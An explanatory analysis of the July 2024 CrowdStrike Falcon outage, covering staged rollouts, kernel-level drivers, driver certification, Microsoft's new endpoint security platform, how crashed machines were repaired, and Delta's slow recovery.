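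The first reason rests on a sensible idea. If the Content Interpreter handles every possible file safely, no file can crash the computer, however badly written. A company could then test the interpreter thoroughly once, release it carefully, and send it new rules throughout the day. Web browsers work in a similar way when they display pages from untrusted websites.

Skipping a staged rollout is safe only if the interpreter can safely process every file, and CrowdStrike's could not. A rule that made the driver do something new posed the same risk to customers as new code.

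Even with a perfect interpreter, a faulty rule could still cause harm. Depending on a customer's settings, Falcon can block activity that matches a rule as well as report it. Suppose an engineer writes a rule to block a malicious named pipe, and the pattern also matches the pipe that a common payroll program uses. The file is well formed and the driver reads it correctly, but the payroll program stops working at every company that uses it with blocking switched on. CrowdStrike lists a jump in false positives, in which the software flags something harmless as malicious, among the problems a staged rollout can contain.

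So a company should decide how carefully to release a file based on how much damage a faulty version could do before anyone stopped it, rather than on the file's form. The rules needed at least as much care as the sensor, because they reached more machines in an hour than a new sensor version would, and customers could not decline them.

CrowdStrike could have kept its short checks and still sent each rule to some machines before the rest, because a staged rollout is separate from the long series of tests that comes before a sensor release. Putting every rule through the whole sensor process would have ended the rapid route, which carried 10 to 12 updates a day.

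### How much does speed matter?

The second reason is more convincing. Meyers testified that intruders now spread faster, which supports it, though he represents a company that sells fast protection.

The Hindustan Times editorial *Lessons on security from Microsoft, FAA, JPMorgan outages* reports that Google said in November 2026 it had found an AI system that, with no person involved, reads a software fix, works out which flaw it repairs, and attacks anyone who has not installed the fix. The editorial adds that organisations can typically take more than a month to fully fix their software.

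This evidence applies differently to security fixes and detection rules. When a company releases a fix in stages, attackers can get a copy from the first stage, study it, and attack the machines still waiting, which increases the risk to the last group. A detection rule like those in channel file 291 usually describes a technique attackers already have. Seeing it early may help them avoid detection, but does not give them a new way in.

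A delay of some hours is also short compared with the month or more that many organisations need to install a patch. During those hours, all the earlier rules and the machine-learning models in the sensor still protect a Falcon customer. Waiting for one new rule therefore does harm only through attacks that the rule would stop and the existing protection would not.

There was little reason to rush out the rules of 19 July. If they were meant to gather data, as stated in CrowdStrike's preliminary review, they were closer to research than to an emergency response. Even if they targeted pipes that attackers were already using, the first rule for this Template Type had been out since March, so delaying two more by an hour seems tolerable.

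### What rings would have changed

Suppose CrowdStrike had divided the 8.5 million hosts into four successive groups, which engineers call rings, and released the file to a new ring each hour. Falcon may have been on more Windows hosts than that, but the proportions would be the same.

| Ring | Share of hosts with the file | Hosts with the file | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (canary) | 0.1% | 8,500 | none |
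| Second | 1% | 85,000 | 1 hour |
| Third | 10% | 850,000 | 2 hours |
| Fourth | 100% | 8,500,000 | 3 hours |

If CrowdStrike halted a staged release within the first hour, a fault that crashes every host would stop at 8,500 machines. The crashes would still disrupt the machines' owners, especially if the company had drawn the whole ring from a few customers. If the ring were spread across thousands of organisations, each would have only a handful of broken computers. However, staging would make nine hosts in ten wait three hours for every update, including the good ones.

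Whether that price is worth paying depends on how often updates fail and how much the delay helps attackers. Let *q* be the chance that an update crashes every host, *N* the number of hosts and *n* the number in the canary. The rollout then saves, on average for each update:

```
q × (N - n) hosts
```

If one update in 10,000 is that bad, which at CrowdStrike's pace means one every two and a half years, staging prevents an average of about 850 host crashes per update. If a crash and an intrusion count equally, staging does more harm than good only if the delay lets attackers into more than 850 additional hosts per update, or about 3.4 million a year, which is hard to believe. But an intrusion can do far more harm than a crash, since the intruder may steal data or encrypt a whole network. If one compromised host is as bad as 100 crashed ones, the threshold falls to between eight and nine hosts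 per update, or 34,000 a year, and staging is no longer clearly better for every kind of rule.

The figures are invented, but they suggest that the wait between stages should depend on the rule. CrowdStrike might wait only ten minutes if the rule targets an attack that is spreading now, but a day if it only gathers data. The calculations hardly ever support skipping the canary stage, because the first few minutes on a few thousand machines catch the worst faults with very little delay.

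#### What the example takes for granted

A staged rollout needs a way to detect crashed machines, but the sensor stops when Windows stops, so it cannot report the problem. CrowdStrike would have had to look for hosts that received the file and then stopped contacting the cloud. Healthy hosts also stop contacting the cloud when they are switched off or asleep, and CrowdStrike released the file a few minutes after midnight in New York, when many people had just closed their laptops. Its engineers would therefore have needed to compare the canary group with similar hosts in the same time zones that had not received the file. For a fault that crashes nearly every machine within minutes, the difference would have been obvious.

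A staged release needs to stop automatically, because people can be slow to halt it even after they notice a problem. On 19 July, CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the file. If a staged release had taken as long to stop, the second ring would have had the file for 18 minutes, and up to 85,000 machines could have crashed, ten times as many as with a prompt halt. An automatic rule, such as halting when the canary group loses several times as many hosts as the comparison group, avoids the delay while people wake up, investigate and agree to stop.

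Rarer faults are harder to catch. If an update crashes one host in 10,000, it will crash 850 machines across the fleet, but there is a 43 per cent chance that none of them is among the 8,500 canary hosts. The second ring would probably contain eight or nine failures, which are easy to overlook among 85,000 computers. The choice of canary hosts also matters, because CrowdStrike's own Windows machines would very likely have exposed the July fault but would miss one that appears only alongside software its staff do not use, such as a hospital's records system.

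### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike promised a staged rollout for Rapid Response Content in its preliminary review, five days after the outage. In its root cause analysis of 6 August, it reported that it had added deployment layers to the system that creates and sends the rules. A new rule now goes to a canary group first. If it passes, CrowdStrike promotes it to successively wider rings, and rolls it back if a problem appears. After each promotion, CrowdStrike allows "bake-in time" to collect data from the hosts and judge the rule's overall effect.

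CrowdStrike took at most 18 days to add staging. That is quick for a change to a system that serves so many customers, and it suggests that the company had left staging out by choice or habit, since a serious technical obstacle would have taken longer to remove. The company's description of the change omits the size of the rings and the bake-in time, and the worked example shows how much depends on both.

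Customers can now also choose where and when Rapid Response Content arrives, and they can subscribe to release notes that describe each update. A hospital can send new rules to its office computers first, as it already could with new sensor versions. However, the machines that wait are also the last to recognise a new attack, and customers who wait rely on others to take the updates earlier. If every customer chose the last ring, the first real test of a rule would again be its release to everybody.

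Microsoft now requires security vendors to deploy updates gradually, with deployment rings and monitoring. The requirement is part of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its programme for companies that make antivirus and similar products for Windows. A common rule has an advantage over voluntary restraint, because a vendor that slows down alone may look worse than a rival that advertises instant protection. However, the rule would not close the gap that caused the July outage if a vendor applied it only to code and exempted detection content as data.

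### The pressure to go faster

A run of outages in November 2026 showed how strong the pressure in the opposite direction can be. *Incidents in the news*, on Hochstein's blog about software failures, lists nine within six days (Hochstein, 2026). According to the reporting, none was an attack. Hochstein found no cause for the outages at the AI company Anthropic, United Airlines and the hotel group Marriott. For the other six, the organisations or officials involved gave at least a partial explanation.

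| Date | Organisation | Cause given | Did it or its officials blame a security repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | hidden defect from a fix in July, exposed by heavy load | no |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | router upgrade that flooded a network | no |
| 13 November | Workday, which runs payroll systems | recovery site wrote to live databases | no |
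| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | software bug in the bank's own systems | not publicly |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | repair of flaws in the programming language PHP | yes |
| 17 November | Apple | internal update | no |

Only the NSA case is a confirmed example of a security repair gone wrong. The agency's internal network for classified information was disrupted for three days. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, said in a television interview that some systems had failed to restart as expected after patching (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same cause.

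It is less certain whether AI had found the PHP flaws. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reported that a spokesperson for Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate intelligence committee, linked the NSA outage and the week's banking outages to botched repairs of the kind that AI discoveries have made urgent. On the same day, Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, wrote that it was still unknown whether a person or an AI system had discovered the flaw.

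The evidence for the banks is even weaker. The *Washington Sun* reported that bank chiefs and the NSA had told Congress that such repairs had caused the outages. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays the story and an unnamed congressional official's remark that organisations were applying more patches at once than their systems could handle. The headline overstates this, because no bank has publicly made such an admission. Chase cited a software bug and said it had no evidence of a cyberattack. The Hindustan Times editorial mentions a fix that triggered the trouble at Chase, but not what the fix was for.

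The FAA installed the routers involved in its failure because its telecom provider was retiring a copper line at a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, which forced the agency to switch to fibre, according to the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy (KUAF, *El Dorado router upgrade blamed for nationwide ground stop*, 2026). The new equipment was misconfigured and overwhelmed older, slower systems across the country with data (King, *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026). The FAA halted departures nationwide for nearly five hours. The agency counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, not all of them a direct result, and said the excess data came from two sites (NDTV Profit, *Six Days, Four Major Outages*).

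A staged rollout would have done little to limit an outage in which a router flooded a shared network, because such a router can stop thousands of machines that nobody has changed. In July 2024 each host crashed by itself, so the damage grew with the number of machines that had the file, and sending it to a small group first would have kept the damage small. Before engineers try a risky router change at one site, they have to make sure that the site can be cut off from the others.

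#### The Microsoft 365 case

Microsoft's failure shows a different limit of staged rollouts, which is that a defect can stay hidden for longer than any canary stage would last. According to the company's statement, reported in Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*, the defect came with a fix for the servers that direct traffic to Microsoft 365, and the fix had been running worldwide for more than three months before anything happened. Microsoft had tested the fix under heavy load, but mainly on weaker hardware, and the defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores.

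It surfaced on 12 November, when three conditions coincided. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists them as reduced capacity, a shift of traffic from its Teams service to the same servers, and the busiest hours in North America. As servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to the remaining ones, which failed under the extra load. In less than two hours, more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive.

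The fix was also harder to undo because it was several months old, and Microsoft's usual methods could not quickly reverse a change of that age. Information Age's *Microsoft issues 'Code Red' after huge global outage* reports that the company has since concluded that its regional failure zones, which are meant to confine a fault to one part of the world, are too large. CrowdStrike's defect had similarly gone unnoticed until a new rule triggered it.

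#### More repairs, less time

Companies are rushing out security fixes, although only one of the nine outages clearly came from a rushed fix. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* reported that Microsoft fixed about 1,400 security flaws in its monthly update for October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier. Forlini writes that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to repair flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told her that staff do not always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit the known flaws in the meantime. He expects the rush to ease once companies have repaired the underlying problems.

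Microsoft's plans illustrate the pressure to deploy security fixes quickly. Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage*, citing a Reuters report on internal memos, says the company wants urgent fixes to go from detection to safe worldwide deployment within an hour. An earlier fix had taken five to six days.

An hour is enough time for a staged rollout. Four rings have three gaps between them, so each gap could last at most 20 minutes, even if writing and testing the fix took no time. That would have been long enough to catch the fault in channel file 291 if a program had watched for hosts that stopped reporting and halted the release automatically. It would not help with a fault that takes a day of ordinary use to appear.

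## What did kernel-level privilege contribute?

Because Falcon's driver ran in the kernel, a bug in it crashed the whole computer. If Falcon had read the rules in channel file 291 in user mode, each machine would have suffered less harm, because Windows would probably have kept running. Falcon's protection could still have failed on millions of hosts at once. A staged rollout would have reduced the number of machines that loaded the file.

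### Why the same bad read has different results

Each user-mode program has its own map of memory, which the processor checks whenever the program reads an address. If the map has no entry for that address, the processor transfers control to Windows. Unless the program handles the resulting exception, Windows ends the program, closes its files and frees its memory. If the program is a security service, Windows can then restart it.

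When a driver fails, it may be halfway through changing a list that other parts of the kernel use, or holding a lock that makes other code wait until it finishes. Windows cannot tell what the driver has damaged and cannot safely finish its work. If Windows removed only the driver, the computer might freeze or write corrupted data to the disk.

Microsoft's published crash dump also shows that csagent.sys was running in the System process, which does the kernel's background work, so Windows had no ordinary program to close.

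### Falcon's drivers and when they start

The driver that crashed, csagent.sys, is a file-system filter driver. Windows calls such a driver when a program creates, changes or deletes a file, and the driver can inspect the operation or block it. Windows handles named pipes through the same system, so csagent.sys could monitor them too.

Microsoft's analysis includes the start settings of four CrowdStrike drivers:

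| Driver | Start setting | When Windows loads it |
|---|---|---|
| CSBoot.sys | 0, early-launch group | before most other drivers |
| CSFirmwareAnalysis.sys | 0 | with the drivers needed at boot |
| csagent.sys | 1 | slightly later, while the kernel is starting |
| CSDeviceControl.sys | 3 | when something requests it |

CSBoot.sys is an Early Launch Antimalware (ELAM) driver, a category Microsoft created so that security products can start monitoring before malicious drivers load. It had finished running and been unloaded before the crash recorded in Microsoft's dump, so it was not the driver that failed.

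The Falcon driver, csagent.sys, loads before anyone can sign in, so a restarted computer could crash again before its owner could do anything. The driver's settings let Windows continue starting if the driver fails to load, but this didn't help on 19 July because csagent.sys loaded successfully and crashed later, when it evaluated the new rules.

### The case for running in the kernel

Security companies want to see what every program does and stop harmful actions before they finish. Sophos, a British competitor of CrowdStrike, describes its five kernel drivers in *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change* (2024). One of them can suspend an operation while a user-mode service decides whether to allow it. A product that detected the operation only from a log could report the attack but would be too late to prevent it.

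Loading early helps defend against bootkits, malicious programs that start before Windows has finished loading. A bootkit can alter the parts of Windows that a security product relies on, so a product that starts after it may receive false information about the computer. CrowdStrike argues that its early drivers let the sensor check that startup is proceeding as expected.

Performance is another reason for running in the kernel, although CrowdStrike's best example concerns feasibility as much as speed. A program can map a file into memory and change it there, and Windows writes the changes to disk later through paging I/O. Ransomware can encrypt files this way without making any ordinary writes. A user-mode monitor would struggle to approve such an operation because Windows may have moved part of the monitor out to disk. Windows would then have to complete one paging operation before the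 monitor could check another.

Kernel access also makes the product harder to disable. An intruder with administrator rights could once easily stop a user-mode security service. Windows 8.1 introduced protected processes, which resist this. Sophos points out, however, that a malicious kernel driver can still end them and that attackers commonly use such drivers. CrowdStrike's driver keeps working if someone disables the user-mode part of the sensor, and it tries to restart that part.

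Windows also required some kernel code from any security company that wanted its product to replace Microsoft's Defender in the normal way. According to Sophos, the company had to supply an ELAM driver before Windows would recognise the product as an antivirus program and switch Defender off.

### What needed to be in the kernel?

These arguments justify a driver that observes and blocks activity, but they do not show that the driver also had to interpret CrowdStrike's rules and compare text with their patterns, which is where the July fault occurred.

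Microsoft proposes dividing the work between a small kernel driver, which collects information and enforces decisions, and a user-mode program, which manages updates and interprets new content. Microsoft made a similar change to Windows when it moved the code that reads font files out of the kernel. Fonts and detection rules are both data from outside, and a malformed or unexpected file can expose a bug in the code that reads it.

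CrowdStrike already ran some complicated analysis in user mode. In 2017, it put its antivirus product's machine-learning engine in a sandbox, which limits what a faulty program can affect. The company says it moves components out of the kernel when it can reasonably assure their security and reliability, but it does not explain why the Content Interpreter stayed in the kernel.

CrowdStrike's sensor may have run in the kernel partly to support old computers. Some customers used Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2, which lack some newer user-mode facilities. The company shipped one kernel-level sensor for all versions of Windows because that was easier to maintain, so newer machines also ran kernel code that the old ones needed. This exposed customers with modern computers to a risk that a separate version might have avoided.

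If the interpreter had run outside the kernel, the driver would have had to send information to another program and wait each time it needed a decision. On a busy server that could slow down ordinary work, and CrowdStrike says some file and network operations are too frequent for anything except a driver. Microsoft accepts that drivers can be faster but says developers can move many kinds of collection and analysis elsewhere. Neither company gives measurements for the named-pipe rules, so the size of any slowdown is unknown. Sophos's driver does wait for answers from a user-mode service, so the design is practical for at least some purposes.

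Both companies accept that kernel access is a trade-off. Microsoft writes that security vendors gain visibility and resistance to tampering "at the cost of resilience", because Windows has limited ability to contain or recover from a kernel fault. CrowdStrike says it designed its sensor to minimise that risk. For example, the sensor switches off certain functions if it finds a Windows kernel version that CrowdStrike has not fully tested. CrowdStrike had this precaution for changes to Windows, but none that worked when its own new rule used an untested field.

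### The certification gap

Microsoft's Windows Hardware Quality Labs (WHQL) certified Falcon's drivers. To get this certification, a company runs Microsoft's tests on each driver release and submits the results. The programme includes automatic code analysis, fuzz testing and checks while the driver runs. Microsoft also scans the driver for malware, then digitally signs it so that Windows can confirm nobody has altered it since.

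CrowdStrike could change a certified driver's behavior by sending it a new channel file. The driver's code stayed the same, so its signature remained valid and CrowdStrike did not have to repeat the certification tests. At 10 to 12 content updates a day, a host that had run sensor version 7.11 since its general release on 28 February would have received roughly 1,400 to 1,700 updates by 19 July, all under the original certification.

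Microsoft certified the program that read the file but had no part in checking the file itself. David Weston, Microsoft's vice-president for enterprise and operating-system security, said in SecurityWeek's *Microsoft's Take on Kernel Access and Safe Deployment Following CrowdStrike Incident* (2024) that the company "would never have seen" the file's contents, which he described as binary code that only CrowdStrike could interpret.

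Microsoft had certified a driver that already contained the bug. SecurityWeek concluded that the content, rather than the driver as such, caused the crash, which puts too little blame on the certification process. However, only a rule that used the 21st field could expose the bug, and such a rule would have been hard to write without knowing CrowdStrike's private file format.

Customers can set Windows to accept only certified drivers, and CrowdStrike recommends doing so for added security. This would not have prevented the outage, because csagent.sys would have met the requirement.

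Certifying the interpreter more thoroughly is a better option than certifying every channel file, which would be impractical if vendors need to send new rules several times a day. The vendor could give Microsoft a description of its file format, and the tests could include files that use every field, leave fields out or contain nonsense. The driver would pass only if it rejected each bad file without crashing Windows. These tests would reduce the risk of a crash but would not show whether a rule blocks the right activity.

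Microsoft has since used certification to influence releases that it cannot inspect. Weston said Microsoft could refuse to sign the drivers of a vendor that ignored its requirements for gradual deployment. He admitted that technical enforcement would be difficult and that Microsoft would rely mainly on transparency and accountability. Refusing to sign would seriously damage a security company's business, but it would punish a vendor only after it had broken the requirements and could not stop a bad file from reaching customers.

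### Would a user-mode sensor have prevented the outage?

If the sensor had evaluated the July rules in user mode, the same bad read would probably have crashed only the sensor's process. The interpreter's error handling, which could not catch the error in kernel memory, might even have kept that process running.

Outside the kernel, the sensor could still crash repeatedly. If Windows restarted its process and the process loaded the same channel file, the sensor would evaluate the faulty rule and crash again when another program created a pipe. Airlines could check in passengers and hospitals could open patient records, but every affected machine would lack some or all of Falcon's protection. This failure would be less noticeable than a blue screen but still dangerous, because an attacker who noticed the gap could exploit it.

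The outcome would also depend on what the kernel driver did when the user-mode process failed to answer. If the driver allowed every unanswered operation, work would continue without that protection. If it blocked them all, programs could no longer create pipes, and many would stop working even though Windows had not crashed. The driver could wait a short time and then allow the operation, but an attacker might try to cause such delays.

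Running a sensor in user mode does not prevent a correctly formed rule from blocking the wrong thing, such as a pipe that a payroll program needs. Weston gave the more severe example of a security product that runs as an ordinary application and deletes a file Windows needs to start.

| Error | Rules read in the kernel | Rules read in user mode |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid memory read | Windows stops | the sensor may stop, but Windows normally continues |
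| Same file loaded after a restart | the computer may crash again | the sensor may crash again and leave the host exposed |
| Rule matches a harmless program | Falcon can block the program | Falcon can block the program |
| Sensor deletes a file needed at startup | the computer may not start | the computer may not start |

In defending kernel access, CrowdStrike also writes that some bugs in user-mode security services can crash a machine, and that moving code to user mode does not automatically make a product more reliable. This is true. Windows treats a few user-mode processes as essential and stops the computer if one of them ends unexpectedly. However, CrowdStrike does not claim that the July bug would have crashed machines from user mode. An out-of-bounds read in an ordinary sensor process would have been much less harmful, so the objection does little to justify interpreting those rules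 in the driver, though it is a good reason to design user-mode software carefully.

Weston considers the choice between kernel and user mode "a much smaller part of the problem" than safe deployment. A staged rollout covers more kinds of error than user mode does, including wrongful blocking and deleted files. But either one would probably have prevented most of the disruption in July 2024. Weston's ranking also suits Microsoft, since it puts more responsibility on the companies that send updates and less on the design of Windows.

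### How macOS and Linux differ

CrowdStrike already sells a version of Falcon without its own kernel driver. Falcon for macOS uses Apple's Endpoint Security Framework, which reports system activity to security programs running in user mode and lets them block certain operations.

Apple gave security companies a year to adopt the framework before requiring it, according to Sophos. The next major version of macOS removed kernel access for all of them. This shows that a large operating-system company can move the whole industry out of the kernel, but Apple had an easier task than Microsoft because it makes the computers as well as the operating system. Microsoft has to accommodate many manufacturers, as well as organisations that keep old versions of Windows for years.

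Linux offers a different compromise, eBPF, which lets a company run small programs inside the kernel under strict limits. Before a program starts, a part of Linux called the verifier checks its instructions and rejects any program it cannot show to be safe. This check should catch errors such as a read beyond the end of an array.

The restrictions also affect where a company can interpret its rules. Sophos wrote in 2024 that Linux had no text-matching functions for eBPF programs and that the verifier's complexity limits made it impossible to write them. Sophos therefore uses eBPF to collect events and do simple filtering, then analyses them in user mode. A rule like the one in channel file 291, which compared text with patterns, would have had to run outside the kernel.

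The safety of eBPF comes with less control. Sophos thinks a Windows version would be useful for collecting information but difficult to use for pausing an operation while a user-mode program decides whether to allow it. CrowdStrike wants to block attacks as well as record them, so eBPF alone would not replace everything csagent.sys does.

Kernel crashes are still possible with eBPF, because the verifier and the code around it are part of the kernel and can have bugs. Some Linux users reported kernel crashes on machines with Falcon in spring 2024, before the Windows outage. The crashes were unrelated to channel file 291, and the reports alone do not show whether the sensor or Linux was at fault.

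### What Microsoft promised the European Commission

A common explanation for Microsoft's failure to follow Apple is that European competition law prevented it. This explanation rests on an undertaking, dated 16 December 2009, that Microsoft gave the European Commission to settle concerns about whether rivals' software could work properly with its own. In paragraph 42, Microsoft (2009) agreed to document the Windows programming interfaces that its own security products use and make them available to other security companies.

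The promise is about equal treatment. It does not mention the kernel or guarantee that outside companies may run drivers there. If Microsoft's own product used a kernel interface, rivals had to have access to it too, but if Microsoft moved its product to a user-mode interface, it could comply by offering that interface to everyone. Microsoft (2009) had described the draft clause similarly in October, as the disclosure of "certain programming interfaces" that its own security products accessed.

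The undertaking limited Microsoft's choices, but it did not legally bar Microsoft from moving all security products, including its own, out of the kernel. Defender, like Falcon, uses kernel drivers, so Microsoft could not have removed competitors from the kernel and kept the same access for itself. It would first have had to build a user-mode alternative good enough for Defender. That would have been expensive, and competitors might have complained to the Commission if the alternative weakened their products.

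Microsoft also said in 2009 that the interoperability measure would last ten years. If so, it ended in December 2019, more than four years before the outage. The text of the promise is weak evidence that Microsoft had no choice in July 2024. Microsoft may still have feared a new competition case if it closed the kernel, since it both controls Windows and sells security software.

### The Windows endpoint security platform

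After the outage, Microsoft began building a way for security products to do more in user mode, and it discussed the idea with security companies at a meeting in September 2024. Some vendors feared losing kernel access, and ESET insisted that it remain an option. Weston told SecurityWeek that Microsoft had no plans to revoke that access, though he did not rule out doing so later.

Microsoft announced a private preview of the Windows endpoint security platform in June 2025. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reported that the company intended security products to run "in user mode just as apps do". The preview began in July for selected companies. In CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*, Weston described it as a minimum viable product, an early version with enough functions for users to test. Vendors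 could choose whether to use it.

The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, security products can now use it to monitor and block activity involving files, processes, the registry (where Windows stores settings) and the Object Manager (which tracks system resources). Windows handles the sensitive work in the kernel and reports relevant events to the product. Windows also has recovery mechanisms intended to restore the system if a product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup.

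General availability lets vendors build on the platform, but it doesn't mean their customers are already using it. Sophos and Bitdefender plan to release their first products for it by the end of 2026. CrowdStrike expects to support it in Falcon in the first quarter of 2027, when Microsoft plans to preview a version of Defender that uses it. ESET has given a date of February 2027, and SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI expect to support it in the first half of that year.

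These releases will not necessarily remove the existing drivers. Alex Ionescu, CrowdStrike's chief technology innovation officer, said the platform would help the company "augment the kernel-level protection" its customers already have. ilsoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* (2026) notes that Microsoft has not imposed a general ban on kernel drivers. Sophos uses two of its five drivers for network traffic, which is not among the areas Microsoft named for the first release. The platform also does not help customers on versions of Windows older than 11.

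For Falcon's customers, the risk depends largely on where CrowdStrike interprets its rules. A similar bug could still crash Windows if CrowdStrike uses the platform only to gather more information and leaves the Content Interpreter in csagent.sys. Moving the interpreter to user mode would make the small remaining driver less of a risk, because new rules would no longer control it directly. CrowdStrike did not specify in its statement which it will do.

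The platform also gives several security companies a shared component. Each had written its own kernel code, so a bug in CrowdStrike's driver did not affect a computer protected by Sophos. Once both rely on Microsoft's code to receive events and block activity, a fault in that code could affect customers of both. Such faults should be less frequent because Microsoft can concentrate its testing on one component, but when one occurs, switching to another security product may not avoid it.

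## Why did repair take days when the file was withdrawn in 78 minutes?

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, which kept it from reaching more machines. Those that had already crashed still had the file on disk, and they had to stay running long enough to download a replacement. Many crashed again before they could, so somebody had to repair each one separately.

### The race at start-up

CrowdStrike withdrew the file by releasing a corrected version. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), a sensor that has both versions on its disk uses the newer one, so a crashed host only needed to download the corrected file. When it restarted, however, two things happened at about the same time:

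- Falcon's driver, which starts before anyone can sign in, loaded the faulty file from the disk, and Windows would crash once a program used a named pipe.
- Windows connected to the network, and the sensor contacted CrowdStrike's cloud to fetch the corrected file.

If a computer crashed before it could download the new content, it restarted and tried again, a cycle technicians call a reboot loop. Stanford University IT's *CrowdStrike Outage Affecting Windows Computers Worldwide* said that many machines should recover by themselves, but that some might crash before the download.

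This is why repeated restarts sometimes worked. Microsoft told customers with virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical server, to keep restarting them. Some had needed as many as 15 attempts, according to the notice quoted in 404 Media's *To Fix CrowdStrike Blue Screen of Death Simply Reboot 15 Straight Times*. If a host has a chance *p* of fetching the file before it crashes, and each attempt is independent, its chance of recovering within *n* restarts is:

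```
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

If *p*, the chance that a single restart works, is 20 per cent, then the chance that at least one of 15 restarts works is over 96 per cent, but it falls to 14 per cent if *p* is 1 per cent. These values of *p* are invented, but a faster connection would raise the real one. CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) advised customers to plug in a network cable because a host connects considerably faster that way than over Wi-Fi.

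### Repair by hand

For hosts that kept crashing, CrowdStrike published these steps on the first morning:

1. Start the computer in safe mode, which loads only a basic set of drivers, or in the Windows Recovery Environment, a small separate copy of Windows for repairs.
2. Open the CrowdStrike folder among the Windows drivers.
3. Delete the file whose name begins with `C-00000291`, and nothing else.
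4. Shut the computer down completely and start it again.

A technician at the machine might need only a few minutes to repair it. But if each repair takes 15 minutes, an organisation with 1,000 crashed computers needs 250 hours of work, or about three working days for ten technicians. Microsoft put more than 5,000 support engineers on the outage (Cable, 2024, *Windows resiliency*), but most repairs still needed somebody with access to the affected machine.

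Disk encryption slowed many repairs. BitLocker, the encryption built into Windows, protects a stolen laptop by keeping its disk unreadable to anyone who starts the machine in an unusual way, as this repair required. The technician then had to type in a long recovery key, different for each computer. Organisations often store these keys in a central directory. If the directory ran on a crashed Windows server, staff had to repair that server before they could look up the other keys.

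Microsoft (2024) released a USB repair tool with two options. One started a small repair system, which needed the BitLocker key but no administrator's password. The other started safe mode, which could often do without the key but needed an account with administrator rights on that computer. Some organisations had disabled USB ports for security. Their machines could start from a server over the network instead, but Microsoft's instructions called for a wired connection and, in the simplest setup, a server on the same section of the network. CrowdStrike's *Building Falcon Windows Host Recovery ISOs* (2024) describes a similar tool that could store all the organisation's recovery keys and enter them automatically, which saved a lot of typing but meant that anyone who lost the USB stick would also lose the keys.

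People working from home had no technician beside them. CrowdStrike made a video showing them how to repair their own laptops if their IT department asked them to. They also had to be careful whose instructions they followed, because criminals were distributing a fake recovery manual that installed password-stealing software. The Center for Internet Security's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* reported numerous phishing campaigns aimed at affected organisations.

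Virtual machines have no USB port, but an administrator can reach their disks from another machine. CrowdStrike told administrators to detach the disk from the crashed machine, attach it to a working one, delete the file and put the disk back. They could also restore the whole machine from a copy saved before 04:09 UTC, but this would erase any later work stored on it. Both methods can be automated, and Cable wrote that virtual and cloud systems were among the quickest to recover. Microsoft sells cloud services, so it had reason to point this out, but the technical explanation is sound.

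CrowdStrike introduced an automatic fix on 22 July, three days after the outage. It added the faulty file to a list of known malicious files in its cloud, so that a sensor would quarantine the file once it connected. The machine still had to reach the cloud before it crashed, but with a good connection this could get it out of a reboot loop, presumably because the instruction arrived sooner than the corrected file.

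### How fast did the machines come back?

CrowdStrike reported that more than 97 per cent of Windows sensors were online at 5 p.m. Pacific time on 24 July, nearly six days after the release, and about 99 per cent at the same hour on 29 July. Both figures are week-over-week comparisons with the number of sensors connected before the update.

They are easy to misread. ITPro reported that 97 per cent of *impacted* devices were running again by 24 July, but CrowdStrike counted all Windows sensors, including those on machines that never crashed. Suppose that 3 per cent of all sensors were missing, and that every missing sensor was on a crashed host. The share of crashed hosts still waiting for repair then depends on how much of the fleet had crashed:

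| Share of all Windows sensors that crashed | Crashed hosts still offline |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 10% | 30% |

CrowdStrike did not publish the share that crashed, so nobody outside the company can tell which row is correct. Even in the first row, about 255,000 computers would still be offline, based on Microsoft's estimate of 8.5 million crashed devices.

The 99 per cent figure has a different weakness. CrowdStrike says the number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so the remaining gap on 29 July was no larger than ordinary variation. Nearly every machine could have been back, or a considerable number could still have been broken. On 6 August, the company's chief executive was still addressing customers whose systems had not recovered.

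The measure also counts a reception-desk computer the same as a server that assigns crews to flights, and a sensor can be online while the service its machine supports is down. The first figure dates from 24 July, so it doesn't show how quickly machines were repaired during the worst days.

### Delta's five days

ITPro reports that Delta Air Lines had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. If each reset took 15 minutes, the job would require 10,000 hours of work, or more than 80 people working around the clock for five days.

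Other airlines had most of their systems running again within hours, according to AJC. United cancelled about 1,500 flights, while Delta cancelled about 7,000. Delta's cancellations affected about 1.3 million customers, and the airline says it lost $500 million, including lost revenue and compensation to customers.

Delta told investors that its staff also had to resynchronise applications after restarting them. To see why this takes time, suppose a server that tracks crews stops at 00:20 and one that tracks aircraft stops at 00:50. The second has half an hour of changes that the first missed, and neither records where crews and planes go after 00:50. Restarting the servers does not correct their records, and until staff correct them, the airline may have a plane at the gate without knowing which pilots can fly it.

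CrowdStrike reasonably cites the faster recovery of other airlines. The same faulty file cannot by itself explain why Delta cancelled nearly five times as many flights as United, so something about Delta's systems or its response must have mattered. But the comparison does not show that Delta was careless, since an airline can also recover slowly because more of its important servers crashed.

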